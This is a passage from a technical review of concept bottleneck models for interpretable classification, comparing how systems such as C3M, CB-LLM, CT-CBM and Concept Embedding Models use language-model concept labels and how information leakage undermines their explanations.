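Tan and colleagues report that adding ChatGPT's labels without mixup could lower performance and that mixup prevented this. It is less clear how much the full method improves accuracy. A 2025 summary of their work includes a table, with a caption that describes the results as "conceptual", in which BERT reaches 80.5% without a bottleneck, 77.4% with one and 94.4% with mixup. A gain of 17 points would be extraordinary, and the accompanying text describes task accuracy only as steady or improved. The table's columns may have the wrong headings, because it also lists concept accuracy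 near 70%, while the original paper reported more than 90% on the human-labelled data.

### A language model as the concept encoder

Ludan and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 as the encoder. In their Text Bottleneck Models, GPT-4 proposes concepts and scores texts for them, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the scores. GPT-4 then proposes more concepts based on texts that the linear layer misclassified. Even after the list of concepts is final, GPT-4 has to score every new text.

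Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that this is not strictly a concept bottleneck model, because GPT-4 detects the concepts at prediction time. It does fit the formula ŷ = f(g(x)), with GPT-4 as g. In practice, it differs from a jointly trained model because nobody trains g on the task. In joint training, the label loss can change a concept score so that it no longer measures the concept it is named after, and that can't happen here.

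In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculate that querying a model once for each text and concept would take about 267 million queries for DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, with its 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts. They note that Ludan and colleagues worked with only 250 texts per dataset. They are less clear about what the linear layer receives, mentioning GPT-4's "output score" in one place and binary labels in another.

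A more recent system of this kind reduces the number of queries to one per text. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) give Claude Haiku 4.5 a text and a list of ten yes-or-no features, and it returns a zero or one for each. These values go into a logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities. Claude also writes the features, such as "contains sports-specific terminology", and revises the list up to fifteen times, using the classifier's mistakes, the share of texts in each class that have each feature, and the accuracy lost when a feature is removed. A new list replaces the old one only if it does better in cross-validation.

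The table gives test accuracy in percent. In the last column, Claude names the class directly, without any training examples, which is the closest equivalent to the same model without a bottleneck.

| Task | First list of features | Revised list | Claude directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| GoEmotions (seven emotions) | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HELOC (credit risk) | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

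Using ten binary answers lowered performance on the news stories by about eight points. The credit risk texts are credit records written out in words, and Claude on its own classified 81% of the applicants as at risk, although only half were. Performance improved there because the logistic regression had labelled examples to learn from and could correct such a bias. The gain on emotions is about two texts in each test set of 100, too few to count as evidence. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that binary features are a bottleneck for fine-grained tasks.

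### Similarity scores and a correction from the class label

Sun and colleagues use ChatGPT only to write the concepts, with one query per class. For Yelp reviews it wrote 248 of them, each belonging to either the positive class ("amazing flavors") or the negative one ("overpriced"). A sentence-embedding model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, then converts each text x and each concept cⱼ into a vector. The concept score is the product of the two vectors:

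Sⱼ(x) = E(cⱼ) · E(x).

This takes about 1.7 hours for all of DBpedia, whereas Llama 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters, took 8.8 hours to label 1,000 DBpedia texts.

However, a text can be similar to a concept that does not apply to it. A complaint about bad jokes resembles the concept "clever and unexpected humor" because both are about humour. Sun and colleagues list the film reviews that most strongly activate each concept in a finished model, and the top review for this concept mocks a film for finding "knees in the crotch" funny. The reviews listed for "great chemistry between actors" include "hayek is stunning as frida", which praises only one actor and does not mention chemistry.

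To improve the scores, Sun and colleagues apply what they call Automatic Concept Correction before training the encoder. The training target for concept j is

Sⱼ(x) if Sⱼ(x) > 0 and concept j belongs to the class of x; otherwise 0.

This correction removes some errors, since a positive review seldom calls a restaurant overpriced, but it also removes correct scores. For example, two diners might both write "wonderful lobster, but far too expensive", though only one of them recommends the place. If both reviews score 0.6 for "amazing flavors" and 0.5 for "overpriced", the correction changes the targets to 0.6 and 0 for the positive review, and to 0 and 0.5 for the negative one. The encoder then has to learn that one review only praises the food and the other only complains about the price, even though both diners wrote the same thing.

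The encoder has no class label when it processes a new text, so it has to predict the class, at least implicitly, before it can produce zeros in the right places. The training targets therefore require leakage, in the sense used in the previous section. The same targets would produce a good classifier even if each class had a list of arbitrary phrases instead of real concepts, as long as the phrases' similarity scores were positive.

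After training the encoder, Sun and colleagues set its negative outputs to zero, because a reader couldn't tell whether a negative value means that the concept is absent or that its opposite is true. The label predictor therefore receives a continuous value of zero or more for each concept. The predictor is a linear layer with a penalty that drives most of its weights to zero, so only a few concepts contribute to each class. The table shows the effect on test accuracy, in percent.

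| Data | RoBERTa alone | RoBERTa with bottleneck, uncorrected | RoBERTa with bottleneck, corrected | GPT-2 alone | GPT-2 with bottleneck, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 94.6 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |
| Yelp (reviews) | 97.8 | 93.1 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.3 |
| AG News | 95.1 | 90.1 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 92.6 |
| DBpedia | 99.2 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.1 | 99.2 |

With the correction, the bottleneck barely reduces accuracy, except for GPT-2 on the news stories, where accuracy drops by nearly two points. Sun and colleagues interpret the gain from the correction as evidence that the concept scores became more accurate, but the class information in the targets would explain it equally well. The uncorrected figures, up to five points below RoBERTa alone, are a better estimate of the accuracy that the similarity scores support.

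Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) report similar evidence in *Gated Concept Adapters*. They rebuilt the system on AG News and measured how closely each concept is associated with a single class. The system scored 0.82, while the four other models they tested scored between 0.39 and 0.51. Human raters still preferred its explanations to those of a rival model.

Sun and colleagues used that rival as a stand-in for both C3M and Text Bottleneck Models, but its results are weak evidence of how accurate either is. They trained it on Llama 3's labels for 1,000 texts per dataset, while their own system had similarity scores for up to 560,000. On SST2, the stand-in reached 92.7% with RoBERTa and 75.2% with GPT-2. In a Text Bottleneck Model, Llama's answers would go straight to the linear layer, so the choice of network would make no difference. The stand-in must therefore be closer to C3M.

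In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) also use similarity for the prediction, choosing the class only from the similarity between the text and the concepts. The values the method uses are therefore graded. Other bottlenecks have to train an encoder or a label predictor, which is hardly possible with a handful of examples. The concepts form two levels, called prototypical and discriminative. Judging by the names, the first level probably describes a typical member of a class and the second separates the class from neighbouring ones. The method also refines the concepts as it runs. Zheng and colleagues report that with as few as ten training texts it does better than earlier bottlenecks and about as well as large language models.

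### Adding concepts until the set is complete

A list of 248 concepts is long for a reader, and nothing guarantees that it covers what the classifier needs. Bhan and colleagues address both problems with CT-CBM, the Complete Textual Concept Bottleneck Model. It starts from an ordinary classifier that developers have already trained for the task, and adds concepts in rounds:

1. Gemma-2-9B, a language model small enough to run cheaply, names the topics of each text. A clustering program groups similar topics, for example "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" under "supernatural entities". Each group becomes a candidate concept, present or absent in each text.
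2. Each candidate gets a direction in the classifier's vector space, which runs from the average vector of texts without the concept to the average vector of texts with it. Its score is the product of two numbers: how strongly the classifier's decisions depend on that direction, and how well a text's position along it reveals whether the concept is present.
3. The first bottleneck contains enough high-scoring concepts for 99% of the training texts to have at least one. Each further round adds more.
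4. In every round, one model predicts the class from the concepts alone, and another also has a side path from the text. When the first reaches 95% of the second's performance, the process stops and the side path goes.

To compute the second number in step 2, Bhan and colleagues count the concept as detected in every text above the median position, which is always half of the texts. A concept that occurs in 5% of texts therefore cannot get an F1 score above 0.18, even if all its texts rank at the top, while a concept that occurs in half of them can reach 1. The score thus penalizes rare concepts, even informative ones such as a hair in the soup.

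The label predictor is again a sparse linear layer. The training labels are zeros and ones, but the encoder passes its outputs to the label predictor as unrounded real numbers. The following table compares test accuracy in percent for BERT. C3M and CT-CBM learn from the same concept labels from Gemma, and CT-CBM selects from those concepts. CB-LLM has as many concepts as C3M but scores them by sentence similarity.

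| Data | BERT alone | C3M | CB-LLM | CT-CBM | Concepts in C3M and CB-LLM | Concepts in CT-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0 | 90.1 | 90.0 | 90.6 | 41 | 12 |
| DBpedia | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 63 | 18 |
| Ledgar (contract clauses) | 95.6 | 97.0 | 95.1 | 96.1 | 78 | 13 |
| Medical abstracts | 62.7 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 56.7 | 57 | 15 |
| Film genres | 91.7 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 92.7 | 68 | 14 |

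On four of the five collections, every bottleneck stays within about a point of BERT or beats it. On the fifth, the medical abstracts, the loss is five to six points. There, CT-CBM's "complete" set of 15 concepts keeps only 90% of BERT's accuracy. The stopping rule allows this because it compares the bottleneck with the version that has a side path, not with BERT. If the rule held on the test data too, that version's accuracy was no more than about 60%.

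Leakage also affects this measure of completeness, and the joint training used to produce these figures encourages it. A dozen unrounded concept values can easily encode one of four news topics, so a set of concepts can pass the test before the named concepts are enough to predict the topic. Bhan and colleagues expect the side path to absorb leaked information during training, but they do not test whether it does.

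Bhan and colleagues report a large improvement in concept detection. With BERT, CT-CBM's F1 scores range from 62% to 93%, compared with 54% to 80% for C3M and 29% to 56% for CB-LLM. Part of this difference arises because CT-CBM keeps only about a quarter of the concepts and gives priority to those that are easy to detect. CB-LLM is also at a disadvantage because Bhan and colleagues had to convert its graded outputs to yes or no for the comparison.

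CT-CBM's own labelling method needs only one query per text, but it produces less reliable concept values. For the main comparison, Gemma judged each text separately for every concept, as C3M requires. When CT-CBM used its own topic lists instead, its F1 score fell from 74.5% to 52.1% on AG News and from 84.5% to 50.4% on film genres. Classification accuracy hardly changed, so, as with the bird photographs, a model could classify well with unreliable concept values.

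### How labelling errors enter the bottleneck

When a language model acts as the encoder, its answer is the concept value, and Butler and colleagues warn that any error passes directly into the classifier's inputs. If each of ten features is right for 95% of texts and the errors are independent, all ten are right for about 60% of texts. The logistic regression is trained on answers with the same kinds of error, so it can give less weight to an unreliable feature, but it cannot correct the value for a particular text.

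In C3M and CT-CBM, the encoder learns from thousands of labels produced by a language model, so random errors do limited harm. If the language model mislabels one text in ten at random, the score that best fits the labels for a review that clearly praises the service is 0.9 instead of 1, which is still above 0.5. Systematic errors do more harm. If the language model labels sarcastic praise as real praise, the encoder will learn to do the same with high confidence.

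The overall tone of a text can cause systematic errors in the concept labels. The language model reads the whole review when it answers a question about the service. If the review is enthusiastic, the model may mark the service as positive even though the reviewer never mentions the service. The concept label then contains information about the star rating before training begins. The remedies for leakage in the previous section would not help, because they assume the concept label is correct. Rounding keeps a score that matches the wrong label, and the information-bottleneck penalty pulls the score towards that label.

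Concept accuracy also fails to reveal the problem if the same language model labels the test texts. The detection scores for CT-CBM, such as 93% on DBpedia, measure how well the encoder reproduces Gemma's answers. Butler and colleagues recommend checking the extracted features separately from the accuracy of the final classification. Developers could do this on CEBaB with the existing human labels, but for most other collections they would have to pay people to label a sample.

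Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, try to provide a guarantee for such labels. They criticise earlier bottlenecks for using a language model's concepts without measuring how uncertain those concepts are. In their method, which works on photographs, a language model lists concepts for each class, and an object detector searches each photograph for them and gives every match a confidence score. The method keeps a concept if its score is at least 1 − λ, so a larger λ keeps more concepts.

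To choose λ, Li and Huai use conformal risk control, a statistical technique that sets a threshold on held-out examples. The user picks a loss between 0 and 1 and a limit α for its expected value. The technique takes the smallest λ for which the average loss on N held-out examples is at most

α − (1 − α)/N.

With α = 0.1 and 500 held-out examples, the average loss must be at most 0.0982. This limit is slightly below α to account for the finite sample. It keeps the expected loss on a new example within α whatever the distribution of the data, as long as the new example and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

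The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the loss. Li and Huai use three losses, which measure how well the chosen concepts match the photograph compared with the concepts of other classes, how fully they cover the concept list for the photograph's class, and how varied they are. Adding a concept, even a false one, never increases any of these losses. The guarantee therefore protects against keeping too few concepts but does not limit how many of the kept concepts are wrong.

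Text would also need another source of confidence scores, because the image method takes them from an object detector. One option might be to ask the language model the same question several times and count how often it repeats its answer. With a few hundred human-labelled texts for calibration, the loss could then be the chance that a text receives at least one false concept label. That is much closer to what a reader of the explanation wants to know.

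### Concepts learned first and named afterwards

Developers can avoid labelling errors by training without concept labels. The network instead learns latent concepts, which are unnamed quantities that it computes because they help with the task. People or language models name each concept later, after looking at texts in which its value is high. AnyBottle obtained its concepts this way, from features that a network had already learned.

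The Gated Concept Adapters of Ranjbar and colleagues are small modules attached to several layers of a text classifier built on a language model such as RoBERTa. Each module converts every word's vector into a short list of concept values and multiplies each value by a gate between 0 and 1, so a concept can count for one word but not another. A weighted average over the words then gives one value per concept and layer, and a second weighted average, with different weights for each class, combines the layers. The final step is linear, so a concept's contribution to a class from a given layer is the layer's weight times the concept value times the concept's weight for that class.

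Training uses the class labels, plus penalties for activating many concepts at once or giving several of them the same role. The concept values can be negative, and a negative value with a negative weight counts in favour of a class. A latent concept may therefore need two names, one for each end of its range.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. In classifying online comments by 28 emotions, the average F1 score fell from 0.523 for RoBERTa alone to 0.459 with the modules, with most of the loss on rare emotions. It fell only to 0.509 when Ranjbar and colleagues first trained RoBERTa on the task, froze it and then added the modules. On AG News, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 94.4%, and the frozen variant reached 95.1%. In detecting toxic comments, the F1 score on the main label was 0.708, against 0.716 for the same network without concepts.

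After training, two language models propose names for each concept from typical phrases and example texts, and a third chooses between them. Ranjbar and colleagues treat the chosen names as descriptions for inspection and do not claim that they are correct. This caution is justified, because the task alone does not determine what a latent concept means. In the restaurant equation, food and service contribute 1.84 · food + 0.98 · service. Replacing this with 1.41 · u + 0.43 · v, where u is food plus service and v is food minus service, gives exactly the same rating for every review. Training only on star ratings therefore does not favor food and service over u and v, and a person who reads the reviews with the highest v might call it "good food", "bad service" or "cooking over hospitality". Penalties on overlap and on the number of active concepts narrow the choice, but they do not refer to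 human concepts either.

Showing that a network uses a latent concept does not establish what the concept means. When Ranjbar and colleagues set the ten most supportive values for an emotion to zero, its predicted probability fell by 0.28, while zeroing ten random values had almost no effect. But the largest fall, 0.49, occurred in a control model with a single module and no concept penalties. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) complain more broadly, in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, that unsupervised concept extraction often produces explanations that people find hard to understand.

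### Were earlier text models binary or latent?

*CLMN* presents its continuous concepts as an alternative to earlier text bottlenecks, which it describes as using either binary activations or latent concepts. The table compares this description with what each system passes on. The last two systems in the table date from 2026, too late for *CLMN* to cover, but they are the clearest examples of its two categories.

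| System | Concept labels in training | Value that reaches the label predictor |
|---|---|---|
| C3M | Positive, negative or unknown, from people and ChatGPT | A score between 0 and 1 |
| Text Bottleneck Models | GPT-4's answers | The same answers, binary or graded |
| CB-LLM | Similarity scores, set to 0 for concepts of other classes | A number from 0 upwards |
| CT-CBM | Present or absent, from Gemma | An unrounded number |
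| Features from Claude | Present or absent | 0 or 1 |
| Gated Concept Adapters | None | A positive or negative number for a latent concept |

CB-LLM is a clear counterexample to the claim, since its concepts are named from the start and its values are graded in both training and use. C3M and CT-CBM fit the claim only if "binary" refers to the annotations, and even then C3M has three states. Bhan and colleagues write that both work with binary concepts, but in their own equations the label predictor receives real numbers. Text Bottleneck Models may fit, depending on which description of GPT-4's answers is right.

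The concept values in C3M and CT-CBM are unrounded scores, not the labels used to annotate the concepts. These scores may well preserve the difference between "decent" and "outstanding" food, which binary values would discard. They also leave the models open to leakage, which was strongest with unrounded scores from joint training.

All the named-concept systems in the table give each concept a single number per text. In a restaurant review, that number can show how good the food was, but it can't also show that the starter was superb and the main course dull, or that the reviewer is repeating a friend's opinion.

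## Concept embeddings: a vector for each concept

A vector can hold details about a concept that a single number would merge. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) gave each concept its own vector in *Concept Embedding Models*. They wanted a bottleneck that stays accurate when the list of concepts is incomplete, and whose predictions still change when a person corrects a concept. An earlier design, the hybrid bottleneck, adds unlabelled numbers to the concept scores. It stayed accurate, but in their tests correcting the scores had little effect on its predictions.

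### From an input to a mixed vector

A neural network first condenses the input into a short list of numbers, h. For each concept i, the model then does the following:

1. Two small layers turn h into an active vector cᵢ⁺, which should represent the concept when it is true, and an inactive vector cᵢ⁻, which should represent it when it is false. Each has m entries.
2. A scoring function multiplies every entry of the two vectors by a weight, adds up the results and applies a sigmoid: pᵢ = σ(w · [cᵢ⁺, cᵢ⁻] + b). All concepts share the same w and b. The result pᵢ is the concept score.
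3. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to the score: ĉᵢ = pᵢ · cᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ) · cᵢ⁻.

The label predictor, a single linear layer, receives the mixed vectors of all k concepts, k · m numbers in total. Training minimises the label loss plus α times the concept loss, so α has the same role as λ in joint training. The concept loss compares the scores pᵢ with the concept labels, but neither loss compares the vectors themselves with a target.

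Suppose m is 2 and the network reads a review that mostly praises the food. The active vector for "good food" is (2, 0), the inactive vector is (0, 1), and the score is 0.7. The label predictor receives

0.7 · (2, 0) + 0.3 · (0, 1) = (1.4, 0.3).

Now the reviewer adds a sentence about the outrageous bill, and the active vector moves to (3, 1). The score can stay exactly where it was. If the scoring function gives the two entries of the active vector weights of 0.5 and −0.5, adding 1 to both entries changes nothing. But the label predictor now receives

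0.7 · (3, 1) + 0.3 · (0, 1) = (2.1, 1.0).

If its weights for these two entries are 1 and −2, the contribution of "good food" to the rating drops from 0.8 to 0.1 stars. The explanation shows "good food: 0.7" for both versions of the review.

A soft score can encode such a complaint only by moving away from its concept label, which raises the concept loss. With concept embeddings, the complaint doesn't affect the concept loss.

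Real models use much longer vectors. For photographs, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues set m, the length of each concept's vector, to 16. Their image network also condensed each picture into 16 numbers, so a single concept's vector can hold everything the network passes on about the picture. With 112 bird concepts, the label predictor receives 1,792 numbers.

### Interventions and random interventions

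To correct a concept, a person sets its score to 1 or 0, and the model then passes on only the active vector or only the inactive one, respectively. The table continues the example.

| "Good food" | Original review | With the complaint about the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Active vector | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Inactive vector | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Concept score | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Vector passed on | (1.4, 0.3) | (2.1, 1.0) |
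| Contribution to the rating | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Contribution with the score set to 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Contribution with the score set to 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

In an ordinary bottleneck, a correction inserts the same value for every text. Here the inserted vector comes from the text itself, so setting the food score to 1 leaves the complaint about the bill in place. The correction therefore doesn't erase other information that the model needs, but the same correction can affect two reviews differently, for reasons the user can't see.

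Ordinary training prepares the model poorly for such swaps. Suppose a review describes good food, but the encoder wrongly gives that concept a score of 0.1. The label predictor then receives mostly the inactive vector, and training on the label loss adjusts that vector to produce the right rating anyway. The active vector contributes little, so it may be of little use when somebody corrects the score.

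Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore intervene at random during training, giving each concept a 0.25 probability of having its predicted score replaced by its true value. When this happens, the vector that contradicts the true value has zero weight in the mixture, so the label loss changes only the other vector. The concept loss still changes both. On bird photographs, models trained this way gained much more from later corrections but were slightly less accurate without them. Probabilities above 0.25 added little.

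Scalar bottlenecks have one number per concept. The same training helped them only a little on the birds, and it made corrections less effective on photographs of faces, where important concepts were missing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that without spare capacity, the label predictor may learn to depend less on any one concept.

### Results on images and synthetic data

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did not test the model on text. They used three synthetic datasets and two collections of photographs:

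- **XOR:** The input is two numbers, and each concept records whether one of them is above 0.5. The label is true if exactly one concept is true.
- **Trigonometric:** The input is seven numbers computed from three hidden ones. The concepts are the signs of the hidden numbers, and the label is the sign of the sum of two of them.
- **Dot:** The input combines two hidden arrows. Each concept records whether one arrow points roughly the same way as a fixed reference arrow, and the label records whether the two hidden arrows point roughly the same way as each other.
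- **Birds:** The photographs show 200 species, with 112 concepts that together determine the species.
- **Faces:** Eight yes-or-no attributes of celebrities define 256 classes, but only six of the attributes serve as concepts.

The table gives label accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. All the bottlenecks use joint training and a linear label predictor.

| Data | Hard values | Soft scores | Hybrid | Concept embeddings | Network without concepts |
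|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 51.3 | 51.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.3 |
| Trigonometric | 77.8 | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 |
| Dot | 48.0 | 48.2 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.6 |
| Birds | 67.1 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 77.1 | 73.4 |
| Faces | 24.2 | 25.1 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 26.8 |

The largest gains are the least informative about the value of vectors as explanations. On XOR, the two concepts completely determine the label. The scalar bottlenecks fail because no weighted sum of two values can express "exactly one of them". A more flexible label predictor could solve the task even from hard values. The embedding model's label predictor is also linear, so it too adds up one term per concept. If each vector depended only on its own input number, that sum could not express XOR either. The model's 99% accuracy therefore shows that at least one concept's vector contains information about the other input number.

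Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed the Dot data to show the advantage of vectors over soft scores. Knowing both true concept values is enough to predict the label correctly in only three cases out of four, because two arrows in the same half of the plane can be more than 90 degrees apart. The remaining 22 points of accuracy must come from information that the concepts do not contain.

The photographs are a fairer test. On the faces, a model that knew all six concepts perfectly would still have to choose among four classes, and the embedding model scored about five points higher than the one using soft scores. On the birds it scored four points higher, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (75.9 to 78.1 for embeddings, 70.4 to 76.3 for soft scores). Koh and colleagues' jointly trained bottleneck had scored higher than both with a different image network, so these figures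 should be compared only with those of the other models in the table. Concept accuracy was similar for all the bottlenecks.

Which model benefited more from interventions depended on whether concepts were missing. On the faces, where some were missing, correcting concepts helped the embedding model far more than the scalar bottlenecks, however they were trained. On the birds, where the concepts are complete, the independently and jointly trained soft bottlenecks tended to benefit more than the embedding model.

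A few wrong corrections reduced the embedding model's accuracy only slightly, whereas the accuracy of the scalar bottlenecks fell quickly. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that the wrong vector still carries useful information about the class. This protects a user who makes a mistake, but it also means that a user who changes "good food" to "bad food" to see how much the rating depends on the food may get a misleadingly small effect.

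### What a reader can check

The readable parts of a concept embedding are the concept's name and its score. A reader can check "good food: 0.7" against the review. Training does not assign names to the vector's entries. The concept labels constrain only the weighted sum of the entries used to compute the score, and the label loss favors any values that help predict the class. In the example, the second entry of the active vector happened to rise when the reviewer complained about the bill. In another training run, that information might be spread over all the entries or appear in the vector for "good service".

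A linear label predictor does not solve this problem. It does allow an exact calculation of how much each concept contributes. With v as the label predictor's weights for the food vector, the contribution is

p · (v · c⁺) + (1 − p) · (v · c⁻).

This resembles the restaurant equation, except that the restaurant equation used the same weight for food in every review, so a reader could inspect it once and predict the effect of any food score. In the embedding model, v · c⁺ is 2 for the original review and 1 for the version with the complaint. The encoder, which is opaque, in effect sets a new weight for food in every review. The sum is correct, but a reader cannot check its inputs against the text.

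Requiring a linear layer can even increase leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained soft bottlenecks with linear label predictors on some tasks that a weighted sum of the concepts could express and some that it couldn't. Leakage was higher for the inexpressible tasks in seven of nine comparisons, and stronger concept supervision generally did not compensate. The encoder learns to compute in advance what the linear layer can't, and stores the result in the concept values. The XOR result shows that this also happens with vectors.

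Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried to measure whether their vectors represent the concepts. Their concept alignment score groups inputs with similar vectors for a concept and checks whether the inputs in each group have the same concept label. On the bird data, embeddings scored 86.1 out of 100 and the soft bottleneck scored 80.8. But the network without concepts also scored higher than the soft bottleneck, at 82.1. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this to concepts that occur only in certain species. A high score shows that one can recover the concept from the vector, but the vector may also contain other information.

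Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' own plots suggest that a concept's vector contains much more than whether the concept is present. The vectors for "has white wings" formed one cluster for birds with white wings and another for birds without. Within each cluster, birds of the same species lay close together. The researchers describe this as a meaningful hierarchy, with the concept at the top and the class below it, but the class information counts as leakage under the definitions used for soft scores.

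### Three kinds of leakage in the vectors

Parisini and colleagues measured how much the mixed vectors, which had 16 entries, reveal about the class, using synthetic data, the bird photographs and images of skin lesions. For each concept, they estimated the share of uncertainty about the class that its vector removes, then averaged these shares over the concepts. Models with a higher average share classified more accurately, while concept accuracy was unrelated to label accuracy. The researchers conclude that the embedding model succeeds largely because its vectors leak information about the class.

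Earlier results with shortened concept lists suggest the same thing. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues kept 28 of the 112 bird concepts, the embedding model's accuracy at identifying birds fell only from 77.1% to 76.8%. If the model classified birds by the listed concepts, removing three quarters of the concepts should have lowered its accuracy more.

For scalar concepts, Parisini and colleagues subtract the information that the true concept value provides about the class, so that only the excess counts as leakage. They could not do this for vectors because estimates for variables of different sizes are not comparable. The share for a vector therefore includes legitimate information, so it is more useful for comparing embedding models than for measuring how much any one of them leaks.

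Parisini and colleagues also found leakage between concepts, where the vector for one concept encodes information about the values of others. The vector for "good food" might also encode whether the service was good. In scalar bottlenecks, giving the concept loss more weight generally reduces leakage, at least up to a point. In the embedding models, more weight made the scores cleaner but increased the information each vector held about other concepts. More frequent random interventions had the same effect. Part of the increase could be legitimate where concepts are correlated, since a vector that represents good food more clearly then also holds more information about the service. But no setting improved concept learning while reducing this leakage, and a developer who checked only the scores would have concluded that leakage was falling.

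*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) says that leakage about the class has both benefits and costs, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable. For example, if the food vector also encodes the service, the contribution labelled "food" in an explanation may actually reflect the service, and correcting the service score does not remove the old service judgement from the food vector.

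The third kind, alignment leakage, can result from the random interventions. When an intervention replaces the score with the true value, the label loss trains only the vector that matches that value. The active vector may therefore become a better guide to the star rating than the inactive one for reviews with good food, and a worse guide for reviews with bad food. A person who corrects a score then selects the vector that predicts the rating better, so the prediction improves even if the label predictor makes little use of whether the food was good.

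Parisini and colleagues found alignment leakage on the birds dataset and one synthetic dataset, but not on the other three. Where it occurred, it increased with concept supervision and with the frequency of random interventions. They also found that some embedding models leaked heavily but, with all concepts corrected, performed as well as a label predictor trained on the true concepts. Good intervention results, a main argument for the Concept Embedding Model, therefore can't show that its vectors leak little.

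### The defence of leakage

The model's first author has replied to such criticism. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, does not deny that embeddings leak. He argues that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage must ignore relevant information and will be too inaccurate to use. The aim should be to control leakage, and he calls it benign if it meets two conditions:

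- **Sufficiency:** The part of the representation that a correction leaves alone contains all the information about the class that the input offers and the concepts lack.
- **Localisation:** What a concept itself reveals about the class sits in the part that a correction changes.

Correcting the food score of a restaurant review should change the model's judgement of the food but keep a complaint about the bill. Swapping one informative vector for another preserves the complaint, and random interventions during training encourage the model to put the food judgement where the swap can change it. Espinosa Zarlenga trains for this directly by adding a second label loss, computed after all concepts are set to their true values. This increased the training time of an embedding model by only about 10%. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, it also made embedding models trained without random interventions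 respond to corrections, which they otherwise did not.

His most detailed comparison uses a hybrid bottleneck with the same 22 concepts and 500 extra numbers. Trained with the additional loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained scalar bottleneck. The two models recognised the concepts almost equally well. He also compared their five largest weights for each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as for two training runs of the scalar bottleneck (4.5). Without the additional loss, the overlap was 2.0. He concludes that the leaky model uses the concepts much as the scalar one does, and that its partial explanations are still useful.

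The comparison shows that leakage doesn't necessarily displace the concepts. But the 500 extra numbers can have a large combined effect even if none of them has a weight among the top five, and they presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy. The test also doesn't apply directly to embeddings, because a concept there has no single weight to compare.

Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, a bottleneck without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining the model's prediction with explaining the reviewer's rating. If a restaurant model with hard values and no concept for price predicts four stars where the reviewer gave two, its concepts can't explain the reviewer's rating, but they fully explain the prediction because they produced it. Faithfulness concerns the model's prediction, and there the leaky model is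 at a real disadvantage.

He concedes that some leaky models hardly respond to corrections, and that his two conditions don't guarantee that a model will respond, because the response also depends on the label predictor. He considers worries about misleading correlations and changed data legitimate, but sees them as problems of neural networks in general.

A later paper he co-authored, *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), goes further and proves that correcting a concept can increase the expected error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. This can happen when the label predictor has learned to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. Suppose the encoder regularly mistakes praise such as "I would sell my car for that lobster" for a complaint, and the model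 makes up for it by adding stars elsewhere. If someone then corrects the food score, the model counts the praise twice.

They tested hybrid bottlenecks on the birds, with 80 different sets of 50 concepts. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But they corrected the concepts in random orders, and in 91% of these the error was at some point higher than with no corrections. Adding a penalty for any single correction that increases the error lowered this to 51% and made the remaining increases much smaller, with hardly any change in accuracy. Corrections did more harm when the concept set was less complete.

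Verghese and colleagues did not test concept embeddings. Concept embeddings may do better, because random interventions during training expose the label predictor to cases in which only some concepts have been corrected, whereas the additional loss covers only the case in which all are correct. But training with random interventions penalizes error in each of these cases without requiring that every further correction reduce it. The vectors of uncorrected concepts can also still compensate for a mistake that someone has just corrected.

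## Rules and equations generated for each text

A concept embedding keeps more information from a text than a concept score can, but readers can't check the numbers that a label predictor uses when it works on embeddings. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*, Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) designed the Deep Concept Reasoner to use embeddings while keeping the final calculation readable. It turns the embeddings of an input into a short logical rule, such as "positive if the food is good and the room is not noisy", and evaluates that rule on the concept scores alone. The rule may differ between inputs.

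De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification*, brought the idea to text and extended it beyond rules. Let sⱼ be the score of concept j and eⱼ its embedding. The prediction for class i then has the form

ŷᵢ = ⊕ⱼ αᵢ(eⱼ, sⱼ).

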